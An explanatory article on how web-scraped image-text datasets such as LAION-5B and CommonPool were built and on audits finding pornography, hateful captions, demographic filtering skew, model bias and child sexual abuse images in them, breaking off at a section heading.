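# Harms in Web-Scraped Image-Text Datasets and Why Some Researchers Avoid Them

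## How web-scraped image-text datasets are made

An image-text dataset is a large collection of pictures, each paired with text that accompanied it on the web and serves as its description. Developers use these datasets to train models that connect words with what pictures show, including image generators such as Stable Diffusion and many models that sort, search or caption photographs. The largest open datasets hold billions of pairs. Their curators copied the pairs from websites with automatic tools, without asking the people who took the pictures or appear in them. Since 2020, researchers who systematically examined these datasets have found a good deal of harmful material, and some now avoid using them. Many of the disputes that followed concern how curators gather and filter the pictures.

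### From a web page to a pile of pairs

Suppose a bakery puts a photograph of its baker on its website. In the page's code, an image tag gives the address of the picture file and often some alt text, a written substitute for the picture, such as "baker holding a sourdough loaf". Screen readers speak the alt text aloud to blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the page.

A web page is first saved in an archive. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has used software to visit and save public web pages since 2008, and it publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million web hosts for that month, and Common Crawl says its November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages. The snapshots include much smaller metadata files, from which a program can extract the image tags without reading everything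 else.

LAION, a German nonprofit, built its two big datasets from these files. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group's software kept the image tags that had alt text, guessed the language of each text, and put the image addresses in a queue. About 300 small rented computers worked through the queue, each fetching 10,000 links in ten to fifteen minutes, so the group could try about 300 to 430 million links a day. The software then dropped any pair with text shorter than five characters or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes, along with redundant images and files that looked malicious.

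A large share of the candidate images never reaches the final dataset. For CommonPool, a later and larger dataset, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (*DataComp*, 2023) extracted about 88 billion candidate image-text pairs from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of them and obtained 16.8 billion.

The text in these pairs often describes the image poorly. According to Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down*, fewer than 40 percent of images on the web have alt text, and the sites that supply it most reliably tend to have commercial reasons for doing so. Nearly 155 million pairs in LAION-5B came from Pinterest and 140 million from Shopify, where shop owners often write alt text to rank higher in search results. Another 72 million came from SlidePlayer, a presentation-sharing site that seems to fill in alt text automatically from the words on the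 slide. Curators therefore need a way to distinguish useful descriptions, such as "baker holding a sourdough loaf," from file names and strings of keywords.

### What CLIP's score measures

LAION did this with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. One half of CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both halves together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. At each training step, they scored every picture against every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted the model so that the true pairs scored higher and the wrong ones lower.

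After enough of this, a picture and a text that suit each other produce lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity expresses how similar, as a single number:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

Here x is the picture's list of numbers, y is the text's list, and |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

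CLIP's lists hold hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose CLIP turns the baker's photograph into (1, 2, 2) and the alt text "baker holding a sourdough loaf" into (2, 2, −1). Each list has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 2, 4 and −2, which sum to 4. Dividing that by the product of the two lengths, 9, gives a score of about 0.44. If the bakery had left the file name "IMG_2041" as the alt text, and CLIP had turned that into (1, 2, −2), the products would sum to 1 and the score would be about 0.11. A curator with a cut-off of 0.3 would keep the pair with the description and discard the pair with the file name.

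LAION used the same cut-off, 0.3, for LAION-400M, its first big dataset. In the release announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) says the group chose that number after human inspection. For LAION-5B, the group lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for all others. Even with these lower cut-offs, the filter removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion images.

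Most similarity scores fall far below the maximum of 1, so a threshold near 0.3 is stricter than it looks. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 images in LAION-5B with a score above 0.5, and the highest scorers were mostly pictures of text whose alt text repeated the same words. They also found that 16 percent of the dataset scored within 0.01 of the cut-off. Raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, more than twice the size of LAION-400M.

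The CLIP score measures only how well a text fits a picture, so an offensive picture or caption can pass if the two match. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's weaknesses carry over into whatever it filters. They used one of the smaller CLIP models because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when they began, and they suspected that it let through more mismatched pairs and lost some good ones. Outsiders cannot easily trace such errors to their source because OpenAI never published the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP.

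### Cleaning and release

LAION and the DataComp team handled unsuitable content differently. LAION ran a classifier for sexual images over LAION-5B and tagged the 3 percent it flagged, but kept them in the dataset to encourage research on curation and let users choose what to exclude. It tried to filter out only illegal content. The DataComp team removed everything its filters flagged, around 19 percent of the downloaded pairs, which left about 13.6 billion. It then removed near-copies of images used in common tests, which left 13.1 billion, and randomly selected 12.8 billion of those to form CommonPool. The team also ran a face detector over the images so that the download script blurs faces unless the user turns this off.

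CommonPool's creators published each pair's CLIP score instead of applying a cut-off. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, therefore treats CommonPool as a "raw" dataset, comparable to LAION's 50 billion pairs before filtering.

Each of these releases is a table that lists every image's URL, text, dimensions, CLIP score and filter results. The table does not contain the images themselves, so each user scrapes the web again by running a script that downloads them from the listed addresses. If the bakery deletes the photograph, later users cannot get it from that address, but anyone who already downloaded it still has it. The file at an address can also change, so Gadre and colleagues publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each image, which lets users detect a swapped file. Their open licence covers the table but not the linked images.

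*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) sorts the people and organizations involved with an image like the baker's photograph into roles. The baker is the data subject, the person pictured. The photographer is the creator, who usually holds the copyright. The bakery uploaded the file, and a site host keeps it online and sets the terms on which others may copy it. Common Crawl archived the page, LAION or the DataComp team curated the dataset, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, distributes CommonPool. The dataset user then downloads the pictures, perhaps to train a model. One person may fill several roles, and a data subject may not even know the photograph was uploaded.

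### The older method

Before CLIP, curators usually started from a list of things they wanted pictures of. Two influential datasets took that list from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups synonyms into "synsets" and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that "husky" falls under "working dog", which falls under "dog".

For *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman sent 75,062 WordNet nouns to seven image search engines over eight months. After removing duplicates and blank images they had 79,302,017 pictures, which they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels so that they all fitted on one hard disk. They wanted to know how large a collection must be before a program can recognise a new picture by finding the most similar ones in the collection. They did not check the labels of the whole collection, but from a sample of 3,526 pictures that they labelled by hand, they estimated that accuracy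 settled at about 44 percent after the first hundred search results.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, put the clean share of Tiny Images lower still, at 10 to 25 percent, and set out to build a cleaner dataset. They too queried search engines with WordNet terms. To get more results, they added a broader word from the dictionary definition where there was one ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw batches of candidates beside a definition and marked the pictures that matched it. Several workers voted on each picture, and the system collected more votes for harder categories. A picture with two votes in favour and none against was 97 percent likely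 to show a cat, but only 83 percent likely to show a Burmese cat. A separate group checked 80 categories and found 99.7 percent of the labels correct.

### Why curators stopped checking

ImageNet was accurate but slow to build. In 2009 it held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and its makers hoped to reach about 50 million within two years. Five years later it held 14,197,122, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Datasets with written captions were smaller still. Radford and colleagues argued that web text is much easier to scale up than labels from paid workers because it is already written. Checking billions of pairs by eye is not feasible. Buschek and Thorp estimate that one person looking at each image in LAION-5B for one second, during ordinary working hours, would need 781 years.

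The argument that models trained on noisy web data can still be good is often put as "scale beats noise". Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested it at Google in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. They collected 1.8 billion images with alt text for a model named ALIGN, then trained the same kind of model on this data and on Conceptual Captions, a heavily cleaned dataset of around 3 million pairs. They measured how often each model, given a photograph, ranked the right caption first. The model trained on the 3 million clean pairs did so 18.9 percent of the time. Training on noisy pairs gave 8.1 percent with 3 million pairs, 15.8 percent with 6 million, 23.8 percent with 12 million and 55.4 percent with the full 1.8 billion. The noisy dataset therefore had to be about four times as large to overtake the clean one, which is a good trade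 when noisy pairs cost almost nothing.

Google's finding that scale can make up for noisy data is narrower than it sounds. The team had already removed pornographic pictures, very small images, and any alt text shared by more than ten images. "Noise" here means text that does not describe its picture, and a test of caption matching cannot show whether scale makes up for private or abusive material. Later work also weakened the case for size alone. Gadre and colleagues held the training code and computing budget fixed and changed only the data. Training on the fraction of CommonPool kept by their best filter gave ImageNet accuracy 6.9 percentage points higher than training on the whole unfiltered pool. A model trained on a selection of 1.4 billion pairs reached 79.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 73.1 percent for a model of the same design trained on the 2.3 billion English pairs of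 LAION-5B. This suggests that a huge pool is valuable mainly because it gives curators more to select from. The selection was still automatic, so the finding supports better filters but adds little to the case for paid checkers.

LAION also built its datasets because companies kept theirs private. OpenAI's 400 million pairs, Google's 1.8 billion, and the 6.6 billion behind BASIC, another Google model, were all closed to outsiders. The biggest public collection, 100 million items from the photo site Flickr, shrank to 15 million once Radford and colleagues kept only those with natural English text. *LAION-400M* (2021) presents its dataset as a community effort to fill the gap, and the *Datasheet for LAION-5B dataset* calls the successor "an open solution to training very large multimodal models". Schuhmann and colleagues add that closed data confines research to a few industrial laboratories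 and stops outsiders from tracing a model's faults to their source. The last point, at least, has held up, because auditors have been able to search LAION's datasets but not OpenAI's.

| Dataset | Released | Size | How curators chose the pictures | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | 2008 | 79.3 million images | Search results for WordNet nouns, unchecked | Recognising objects by finding similar pictures |
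| ImageNet | 2009 | 3.2 million images, 14.2 million by 2014 | Search results for WordNet terms, then votes by paid workers | Training and testing object recognition |
| LAION-400M | August 2021 | About 414 million pairs | Alt text with a CLIP score of at least 0.3 | Research on large models without private data |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion pairs | Alt text with a CLIP score of at least 0.28 (English) or 0.26 | The same, at the scale of company datasets |
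| CommonPool | April 2023 | 12.8 billion pairs | Alt text after removal of flagged content, no CLIP cut-off | A common pool for comparing filters |

### Training sets, benchmarks and the models that use them

LAION advised against using its datasets in products, and the DataComp team intended CommonPool for academic research. Developers nevertheless trained image generators on LAION data, including Stable Diffusion (parts of LAION-5B), Google's Imagen (part of LAION-400M) and Midjourney. It is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool, because companies seldom disclose their training data, but Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets. Researchers still use the older LAION datasets, and most open re-creations of CLIP rely on them, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

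In all these uses, the dataset is a training set, the data from which a model learns. A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers compare finished models, and one dataset can serve as both. From 2010 ImageNet's makers ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of its categories. In 2012 entrants received 1,281,167 labelled training images, another 50,000 for checking their progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Russakovsky and colleagues considered Tiny Images less suitable as a benchmark because its unchecked labels contained so many errors.

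CLIP can be tested on ImageNet without being trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures. The tester writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a whippet", and the text that CLIP scores as the best match for a picture counts as its answer. On this test, Radford and colleagues' CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard model trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. LAION used the same test to show that its data was good enough. Its smallest CLIP model, trained on LAION-400M, scored 62.9 percent against 63.3 for OpenAI's equivalent, though the gap grew to 2.8 points for the largest model. ImageNet therefore still influences research as a benchmark, even when developers train on other data.

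Scraping complicates such tests because ImageNet's pictures also came from the web. A dataset of billions of web pictures may well include some of them, and a model trained on the test pictures can get a misleadingly high score. Google's team and the DataComp team searched their data for near-copies of test pictures and deleted them before training. Schuhmann and colleagues did not think the overlap was serious enough to threaten their results, and left measuring it to future work.

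## Sexual, violent and hateful content

Toxic content is a loose term for pictures and text that are sexually explicit, violent, threatening or hateful. Hate speech, in this field, means text that attacks people for attributes such as race, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. Consent also matters, because a photograph taken secretly of a woman on a beach may wrong her even if it is less explicit than professional pornography.

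Auditors have found this material in three forms that people often conflate. Some image-text pairs contain a harmful picture. Others contain a harmless picture with a harmful caption, such as an ordinary portrait of a woman beside a text about sexual violence. And sometimes a harmless query, such as "aunty", returns pornography in a search tool that runs on the dataset. The difference matters for measurement because an image-only classifier cannot detect a harmful caption, and search results depend on how the tool ranks pictures as well as on which pictures the dataset contains.

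### Voyeuristic pictures in ImageNet

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) searched for sexual images in ImageNet, whose pictures people had checked by hand. They used the 1,000-category version from the yearly contest. Its roughly 1.3 million images were too many to look through, so they narrowed the search with a classifier, which gave each image a probability for each of five types: drawings, pornographic cartoons, neutral, porn and "sexy". They added up the three sexual types to get a score between 0 and 1, then averaged the scores within each category. The five categories that stood out were all women's clothing: bikini (0.86), two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), miniskirt (0.62) and brassiere (0.61).

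This left about 7,000 images, which five volunteers labelled by hand. An image counted only if the volunteers all agreed that it belonged to one of four groups: voyeuristic beach photographs, upskirt photographs, exposed private parts, or verifiable pornography. Sixty-one images met that test, and 24 of them were voyeuristic beach photographs in the bikini category.

The count of 61 is a minimum for the dataset, because the volunteers had to be unanimous and nobody searched the other 995 categories in the same way. The kimono category, which was not on the shortlist, contained a picture with exposed genitals by the art photographer Nobuyoshi Araki. According to the paper, merely possessing a copy would be a crime in some countries. The classifier's scores are a poor guide on their own. The average bikini picture scored 0.86, yet the volunteers agreed on only a few dozen harmful images, so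 the classifier was probably responding mostly to bare skin.

ImageNet's paid checkers missed these pictures because they voted only on whether each one matched its category. A voyeuristic photograph of a woman in a bikini matches "bikini". Prabhu and Birhane argue that explicitly telling the checkers to reject such images would have kept them out.

### The LAION-400M audit

LAION-400M was checked only by automatic filters, not by people. Soon after its release in August 2021, people who tried LAION's public search page complained that innocent queries returned pornography. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested the page on 12 September 2021. Queries such as "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and "Latina" all returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some showed rape scenes, and others were doctored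 pictures of female celebrities.

LAION had estimated that less than 1 percent of the dataset was unsuitable. That estimate could be consistent with the audit, because 1 percent of 414 million is still about 4 million pictures, enough to fill the first page of results for any word that pornographic captions use often. The auditors found that words such as "mom", "nun" and "sister" were common in the alt text of explicit pictures, and they attributed much of this to sites writing alt text to attract search engines.

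The auditors recognised that the search tool, rather than the dataset, might be to blame, so they also counted captions. For every caption containing a given word, they checked whether the caption or the image's web address also contained one of seven keywords, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". They then looked up LAION's flags for the same images. LAION had used CLIP to mark each image as "unlikely" to be NSFW, "unsure" or "NSFW".

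| Search word | Captions with the word | Of these, also a sexual keyword | LAION's flag: unlikely | Unsure | NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 | 2,291 | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.5%) | 1,623 | 863 | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 | 5,724 | 918 |

"Desi" is a word for people and things from South Asia. About a third of the captions that contained it came with a sexual keyword. LAION's filter marked only 164 of those 11,782 pairs (1.4 percent) as NSFW and rated 79 percent unlikely to be a problem.

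### Does the keyword count hold up?

Birhane and colleagues describe a "simple string-match" and do not mention limiting it to whole words. If it also matched parts of words, it could have flagged harmless text, because "photo" and "hotel" contain "hot", "unisex" contains "sex", and "grape" contains "rape".

The auditors probably matched "desi" only as a whole word. Matching any string of letters would also have found "design", "designer" and "desire", and "design" alone should appear in far more than the 34,516 captions they found, about one in 12,000, because so much of the dataset's text comes from online shops. The counts don't show whether they matched the keywords the same way. The keyword check also covered web addresses, where words seldom stand between spaces and a folder named "photos" is ordinary, so some of the 11,782 pairs may well be harmless pictures from such folders.

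The list could also miss pornographic material, since it includes "xxxx" but not "xxx" or "nude". The auditors did not report how many hits each keyword produced or run a neutral word such as "wedding" for comparison. The 34.1 percent therefore does not measure how much "Desi" material is pornographic. The row for "nun" allows a rough check. If innocent hits were about equally common for every search word, they could account for at most 16.5 percent of the captions, which would leave roughly half of the "Desi" hits unexplained.

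The finding about LAION's filter holds up better. Even if all 164 flagged pairs were sexual, the filter could have caught at least half of the sexual pairs only if no more than 328 of the 11,782 pairs, or fewer than 3 percent, were sexual. That is hard to reconcile with the pages of pornography that the auditors saw. However, the result depends on how "unsure" images are treated. A cautious user who also dropped them would have removed 21 percent of the "Desi" hits, 41 percent of the "nun" hits and 62 percent of the "Latina" hits.

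The same audit shows how a harmful caption can get past CLIP. The auditors used CLIP to score a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins against two texts. A plain description of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while a text that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's cut-off of 0.3 would have discarded the accurate text and kept the sexist one. The auditors made up both texts and did not measure how often such errors occur, so the example shows only that they can happen.

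### Hate in captions at two dataset sizes

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, measured harmful captions directly. They compared LAION-400M with the 2.3 billion English pairs of LAION-5B, drawing 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran each caption through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier that detects misogyny and racism. For every caption it gives three probabilities: that the text is hateful, that it targets particular people or groups, and that it is aggressive. The authors then computed a "hate content rate":

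rate = 100 × (captions with any of the three probabilities above 0.5) / (captions sampled)

The rate was 0.298 percent of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in the larger dataset. At those rates, the full datasets would contain about 1.2 million and 8 million such captions, respectively. The difference is not due to chance in sampling, because it also appeared in a comparison of the datasets' separate files.

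The paper's headline figure, a "nearly 12%" increase in hate, is relative. The paper compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger dataset with the highest plausible rate for the smaller one, which gives (0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304, or about 12%. In absolute terms, the measured rate rose by about 46 captions in every 100,000.

It is less clear that size caused the rise. The authors note that LAION also lowered its CLIP cut-off between the two datasets, and they suggest that the later scrape may have drawn on worse parts of the web. Two datasets are not enough to separate these explanations.

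The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. It rated a political headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants as very likely to be hateful (0.902), and gave a higher score (0.967) to a caption that reads like the title of a pornographic video. The paper does not report how often people agreed with the classifier's verdicts on alt text. Where it flags only 3 captions in 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.3 percent would account for all of them. The authors say they knew of no research on how the classifier handles different varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the work with different tools.

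### What NSFW filters catch and miss

*Into the LAION's Den* also compared the captions with the results of LAION's image filter, which is newer than the filter for LAION-400M. Pysentimiento rated 6.25 percent of captions as probably hateful among pictures that the filter flagged, and 0.24 percent among pictures that passed. Harmful pictures and harmful captions therefore tend to occur together, but because about 97 percent of the dataset passes the filter, more than half of the hateful captions accompany pictures that passed. Birhane and colleagues found captions about sexual violence against women next to inoffensive images, and they recommend filtering text and pictures together.

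To filter captions in CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues on the DataComp team used Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for seven kinds of toxicity, including insults, threats and sexual explicitness. They discarded any image-text pair whose caption scored above 0.1 on any of the seven. They noticed that some sexual captions still remained, and that the classifier struggled with acronyms, innuendo and languages other than English. A stricter cut-off was not a solution, because at 0.01 Detoxify flagged a third of all captions as obscene.

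For pictures, they retrained LAION's classifier, which reached 97.4 percent accuracy on a hand-labelled test set. Accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to how often the classifier errs on ordinary web pictures. On 40,000 random images from the candidate pool, it flagged 14.4 percent at the team's preferred cut-off of 0.1, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5 percent of them. Google's detector therefore passed at least three quarters of the images that the DataComp classifier flagged. Google's detector makes mistakes too, but the gap suggests that the team threw out a great many harmless pictures to miss few explicit ones.

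Some explicit material still got through the NSFW filter. *Who's in and who's out?* sorted the websites behind about 400,000 CommonPool pairs by type and found 4,104 pairs from sites that host pornography, extremism and similar content. A manual review of the captions found 211 that were sexually explicit, all of which had passed the filter. Extrapolated to the whole dataset, that is between 6.3 and 7.2 million captions. This is a low estimate because the review covered only English text from sites already known to be unsuitable. The CLIP filter keeps 30 percent of pairs overall but kept only 11 of the 211 explicit captions, so it removed most of them in this sample even though it was not designed to.

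Recent curators combine several filters. For *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, the curators first dropped 1.29 million LAION images that were missing from a vetted re-release. They then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of three NSFW classifiers flagged, accepting some false alarms in order to miss fewer NSFW images. The two steps removed 2.1 percent of the images and left 118.6 million. As a final check, the curators looked through the 100 images most similar to a small set of known NSFW images and found no more NSFW content. A check of that size can reveal a large failure but would easily miss rare material.

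### Who gets filtered out

Filters can also remove data about some groups more often than others. *Who's in and who's out?* compared 12.8 million CommonPool pairs before and after a CLIP filter kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. The filter kept captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" or "transgender" much less often than captions with other identity words. It kept 48 percent of English captions, the highest share of any language, which is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. It generally kept a smaller share of pairs from non-Western websites than from Western ones.

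For pictures, the study used Amazon's face analysis software to guess the gender and age of people in about 11,000 images that each showed a single face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards. The study calls this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group with few pictures to begin with loses a larger share of them. Filtering was especially likely to remove images of older women and younger men.

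The pattern is not uniform. Among faces that software grouped by race, the filter removed pictures in the Asian group most often, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups. These categories are the software's guesses, and the study does not claim that CLIP rejects pictures because of who is in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with poor alt text. Words such as "lesbian" and "gay" are also common on pornographic sites, where captions tend to be strings of keywords, and that could explain part of the gap.

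The audit began after CommonPool's NSFW filtering and did not examine that step, so its result does not show how NSFW filters behave. Indirect evidence suggests that toxicity classifiers have a similar problem. Earlier research found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets rated tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. A curator who tightens a text filter to protect minorities from abuse may therefore remove more of what those minorities write. I know of no comparable count for the NSFW filters on CommonPool or LAION.

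### What reaches the models

Harmful pairs matter most if models learn from them. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using open versions of CLIP with the same design trained separately on LAION-400M and the larger English dataset. They used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. The subjects all wear the same grey T-shirt.

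The authors gave each model eight labels, including "human being", "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal". Seven of them came from a test that OpenAI had run on CLIP itself. The model compared each face with sentences such as "A photo of a criminal", and a formula turned the eight similarity scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(100 × cᵢ) / (exp(100 × c₁) + … + exp(100 × c₈))

Here cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the face and the sentence for label i. Multiplying by 100 exaggerates small differences. If a face scores 0.25 for "criminal" and 0.24 for "human being", the model rates "criminal" 2.7 times as likely. With a gap of 0.03, it would be 20 times as likely.

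The table gives the percentage of men's portraits for which "criminal" ranked highest, first for LAION-400M and then for the larger dataset.

| Model design | Size | Black men | White men | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million parameters | 89 → 49 | 63 → 27 | 26 → 23 |
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million parameters | 99 → 80 | 89 → 33 | 10 → 46 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million parameters | 12 → 77 | 8 → 61 | 4 → 16 |

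When trained on more data, the large model labeled many more men as criminals, and the rate for Latino men rose from 2 to 71 percent. The two small models labeled fewer men as criminals when trained on more data. The study covers 14 model versions, but only these three designs were trained on both dataset sizes, so the claim that more data makes things worse rests on the large design alone. The gap between Black and White men is a more consistent sign of trouble, since it widened in two of the three designs, including one where the overall rate fell.

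An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), had reported that the average "criminal" score for Black men's faces nearly tripled with the larger dataset, from 0.22 to 0.65, while accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 percentage points. The 2024 results show that the rise does not hold for every model. Mozilla Foundation's press release, *New research scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), said that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but its headline claim did not mention model size.

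Birhane and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They write that anyone could flip the results by choosing different labels, sentences or models, and that training details outside their control probably played a part. They add that they made the most standard choices available and still got alarming results. The experiment cannot show that hateful captions were responsible, because that would require comparing two models that differ only in whether such captions were removed from the training data.

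Some independent evidence supports the idea that models trained on larger datasets learn more human prejudice. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the bias of judging people's character from their faces. They found that dataset size predicted how closely the structure of this bias in CLIP models resembled its structure in humans. Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP to process prompts also learned the bias.

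### Does cleaner data make safer models?

*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a more direct test on image generators, which were trained on sets with different shares of unsafe pictures. In one comparison, a model whose training set was 1.2 percent unsafe produced unsafe output 18.5 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent for a model trained on no unsafe pictures. Removing all the unsafe pictures therefore prevented only about a fifth of the unsafe output. The rate without unsafe pictures did not depend on which safety filter the researchers used, and it was higher, at 23.1 percent, when they trained on real images instead of synthetic ones.

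Part of the explanation may be that generators often use a ready-made text encoder, the component that processes the prompt, and this encoder was trained on other data. A generator might also combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

In the same experiments, image quality showed no systematic decline when the researchers removed unsafe pictures before training. However, the safety benefit did not last well through fine-tuning, the further training that developers usually do before releasing a model. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on only safe pictures, unsafe output rose in every case. At one scale, it rose most for the model with the cleanest start, from 16.6 to 25.3 percent.

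Developers can also try to repair a model after training, but this tends to have larger drawbacks. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report that earlier attempts to make CLIP safer greatly reduced its general performance. They blame methods that push each unsafe concept towards a single fixed safe substitute, which disturbs what the model has learned about related concepts. Their method changes the model as little as possible, and it recovered up to 8 percent of accuracy compared with earlier methods on tasks the model was not specifically trained for.

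## Images of child sexual abuse

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, means photographs and videos of the sexual abuse of children. Many national laws still call it child pornography. Auditors could measure pornography and hate in the datasets because anyone may search them and look at the results. Using that method for CSAM is illegal, so researchers know much less about how much of it the datasets contain.

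Most countries make it a crime merely to possess an image of child sexual abuse. The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC) has reviewed national laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) since 2006. In its tenth review, ICMEC (2023) found only 10 countries with no law specifically on CSAM. Another 48 had partial laws, and 28 of those did not criminalize possession without intent to distribute.

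A picture of abuse records a crime against a particular child, and every new copy exposes that person again. One survivor, whose lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI is discussed below, first came to the attention of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the early 2000s. Images of her abuse have circulated online for nearly two decades, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026).

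In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that the law forbids researchers to search datasets for images of child sexual abuse but obliges them to report any they find by accident. Before 2023, he said, the evidence about LAION's data was therefore anecdotal. People mentioned pictures they had seen or captions that worried them, but nobody had counted the images.

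### Hash matching

Researchers usually check a dataset for known abuse images by hash matching, which compares images by their hashes, or digital fingerprints. Child-protection organizations that may lawfully examine abuse images keep lists of the hashes of images they have already identified. A program can compare the hashes of a dataset's images with such a list without anyone having to look at the images.

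A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file, and even a small change to the file produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashes depend on what the picture looks like, so close copies get similar hashes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many online platforms use, is a perceptual hash. Whoever uses a perceptual hash has to choose a threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Hash lists cannot identify an image that nobody has reported yet.

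### The Stanford study of LAION-5B

Thiel's team began work in about September 2023, after an outsider brought them a sample of suspicious-looking LAION-5B entries and said that nobody had acted on the warning. PhotoDNA found no matches in that sample. The team then sampled the parts of the dataset that seemed most likely to contain abuse images and found matches.

The Stanford researchers sent web addresses to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched and checked each picture, so no Stanford computer stored them. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully look at such material. The staff separated real abuse images from false matches and from pictures of people whose age they could not judge. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed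 no abuse content and reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre so that the source images could be taken offline.

The team then used the confirmed matches as starting points for a similarity search. They used CLIP's lists of numbers to find the pictures in the dataset that most resembled each match in subject, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA to check. The Canadian checks mattered partly because a false match among the starting points would have led to irrelevant pictures. The team also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, meant to recognise abuse images not on any list, and compared cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with the fingerprints in LAION's own metadata.

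*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known abuse images, plus new candidates that outside parties later verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties had validated 1,008. Some images appeared more than once.

These numbers are probably minimums. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined just over 32 million entries, about half of one percent of LAION-5B. Checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years at the PhotoDNA service's default limit of five queries a second. About 30 percent of the addresses the team tried were already dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other pictures, the 1,008 validated images would correspond to about 1,440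 in the original dataset, and to more if abuse images disappeared faster, as one would hope. PhotoDNA also recognises only known images, and the Canadian staff set aside pictures whose subjects might have been either teenagers or adults.

Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30 to 50 percent higher than the study could detect, and offered a "gut feeling" of two to five times as many. The first estimate follows roughly from the dead links, while LAION later disputed guesses like the second.

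### Does a list of links contain the pictures?

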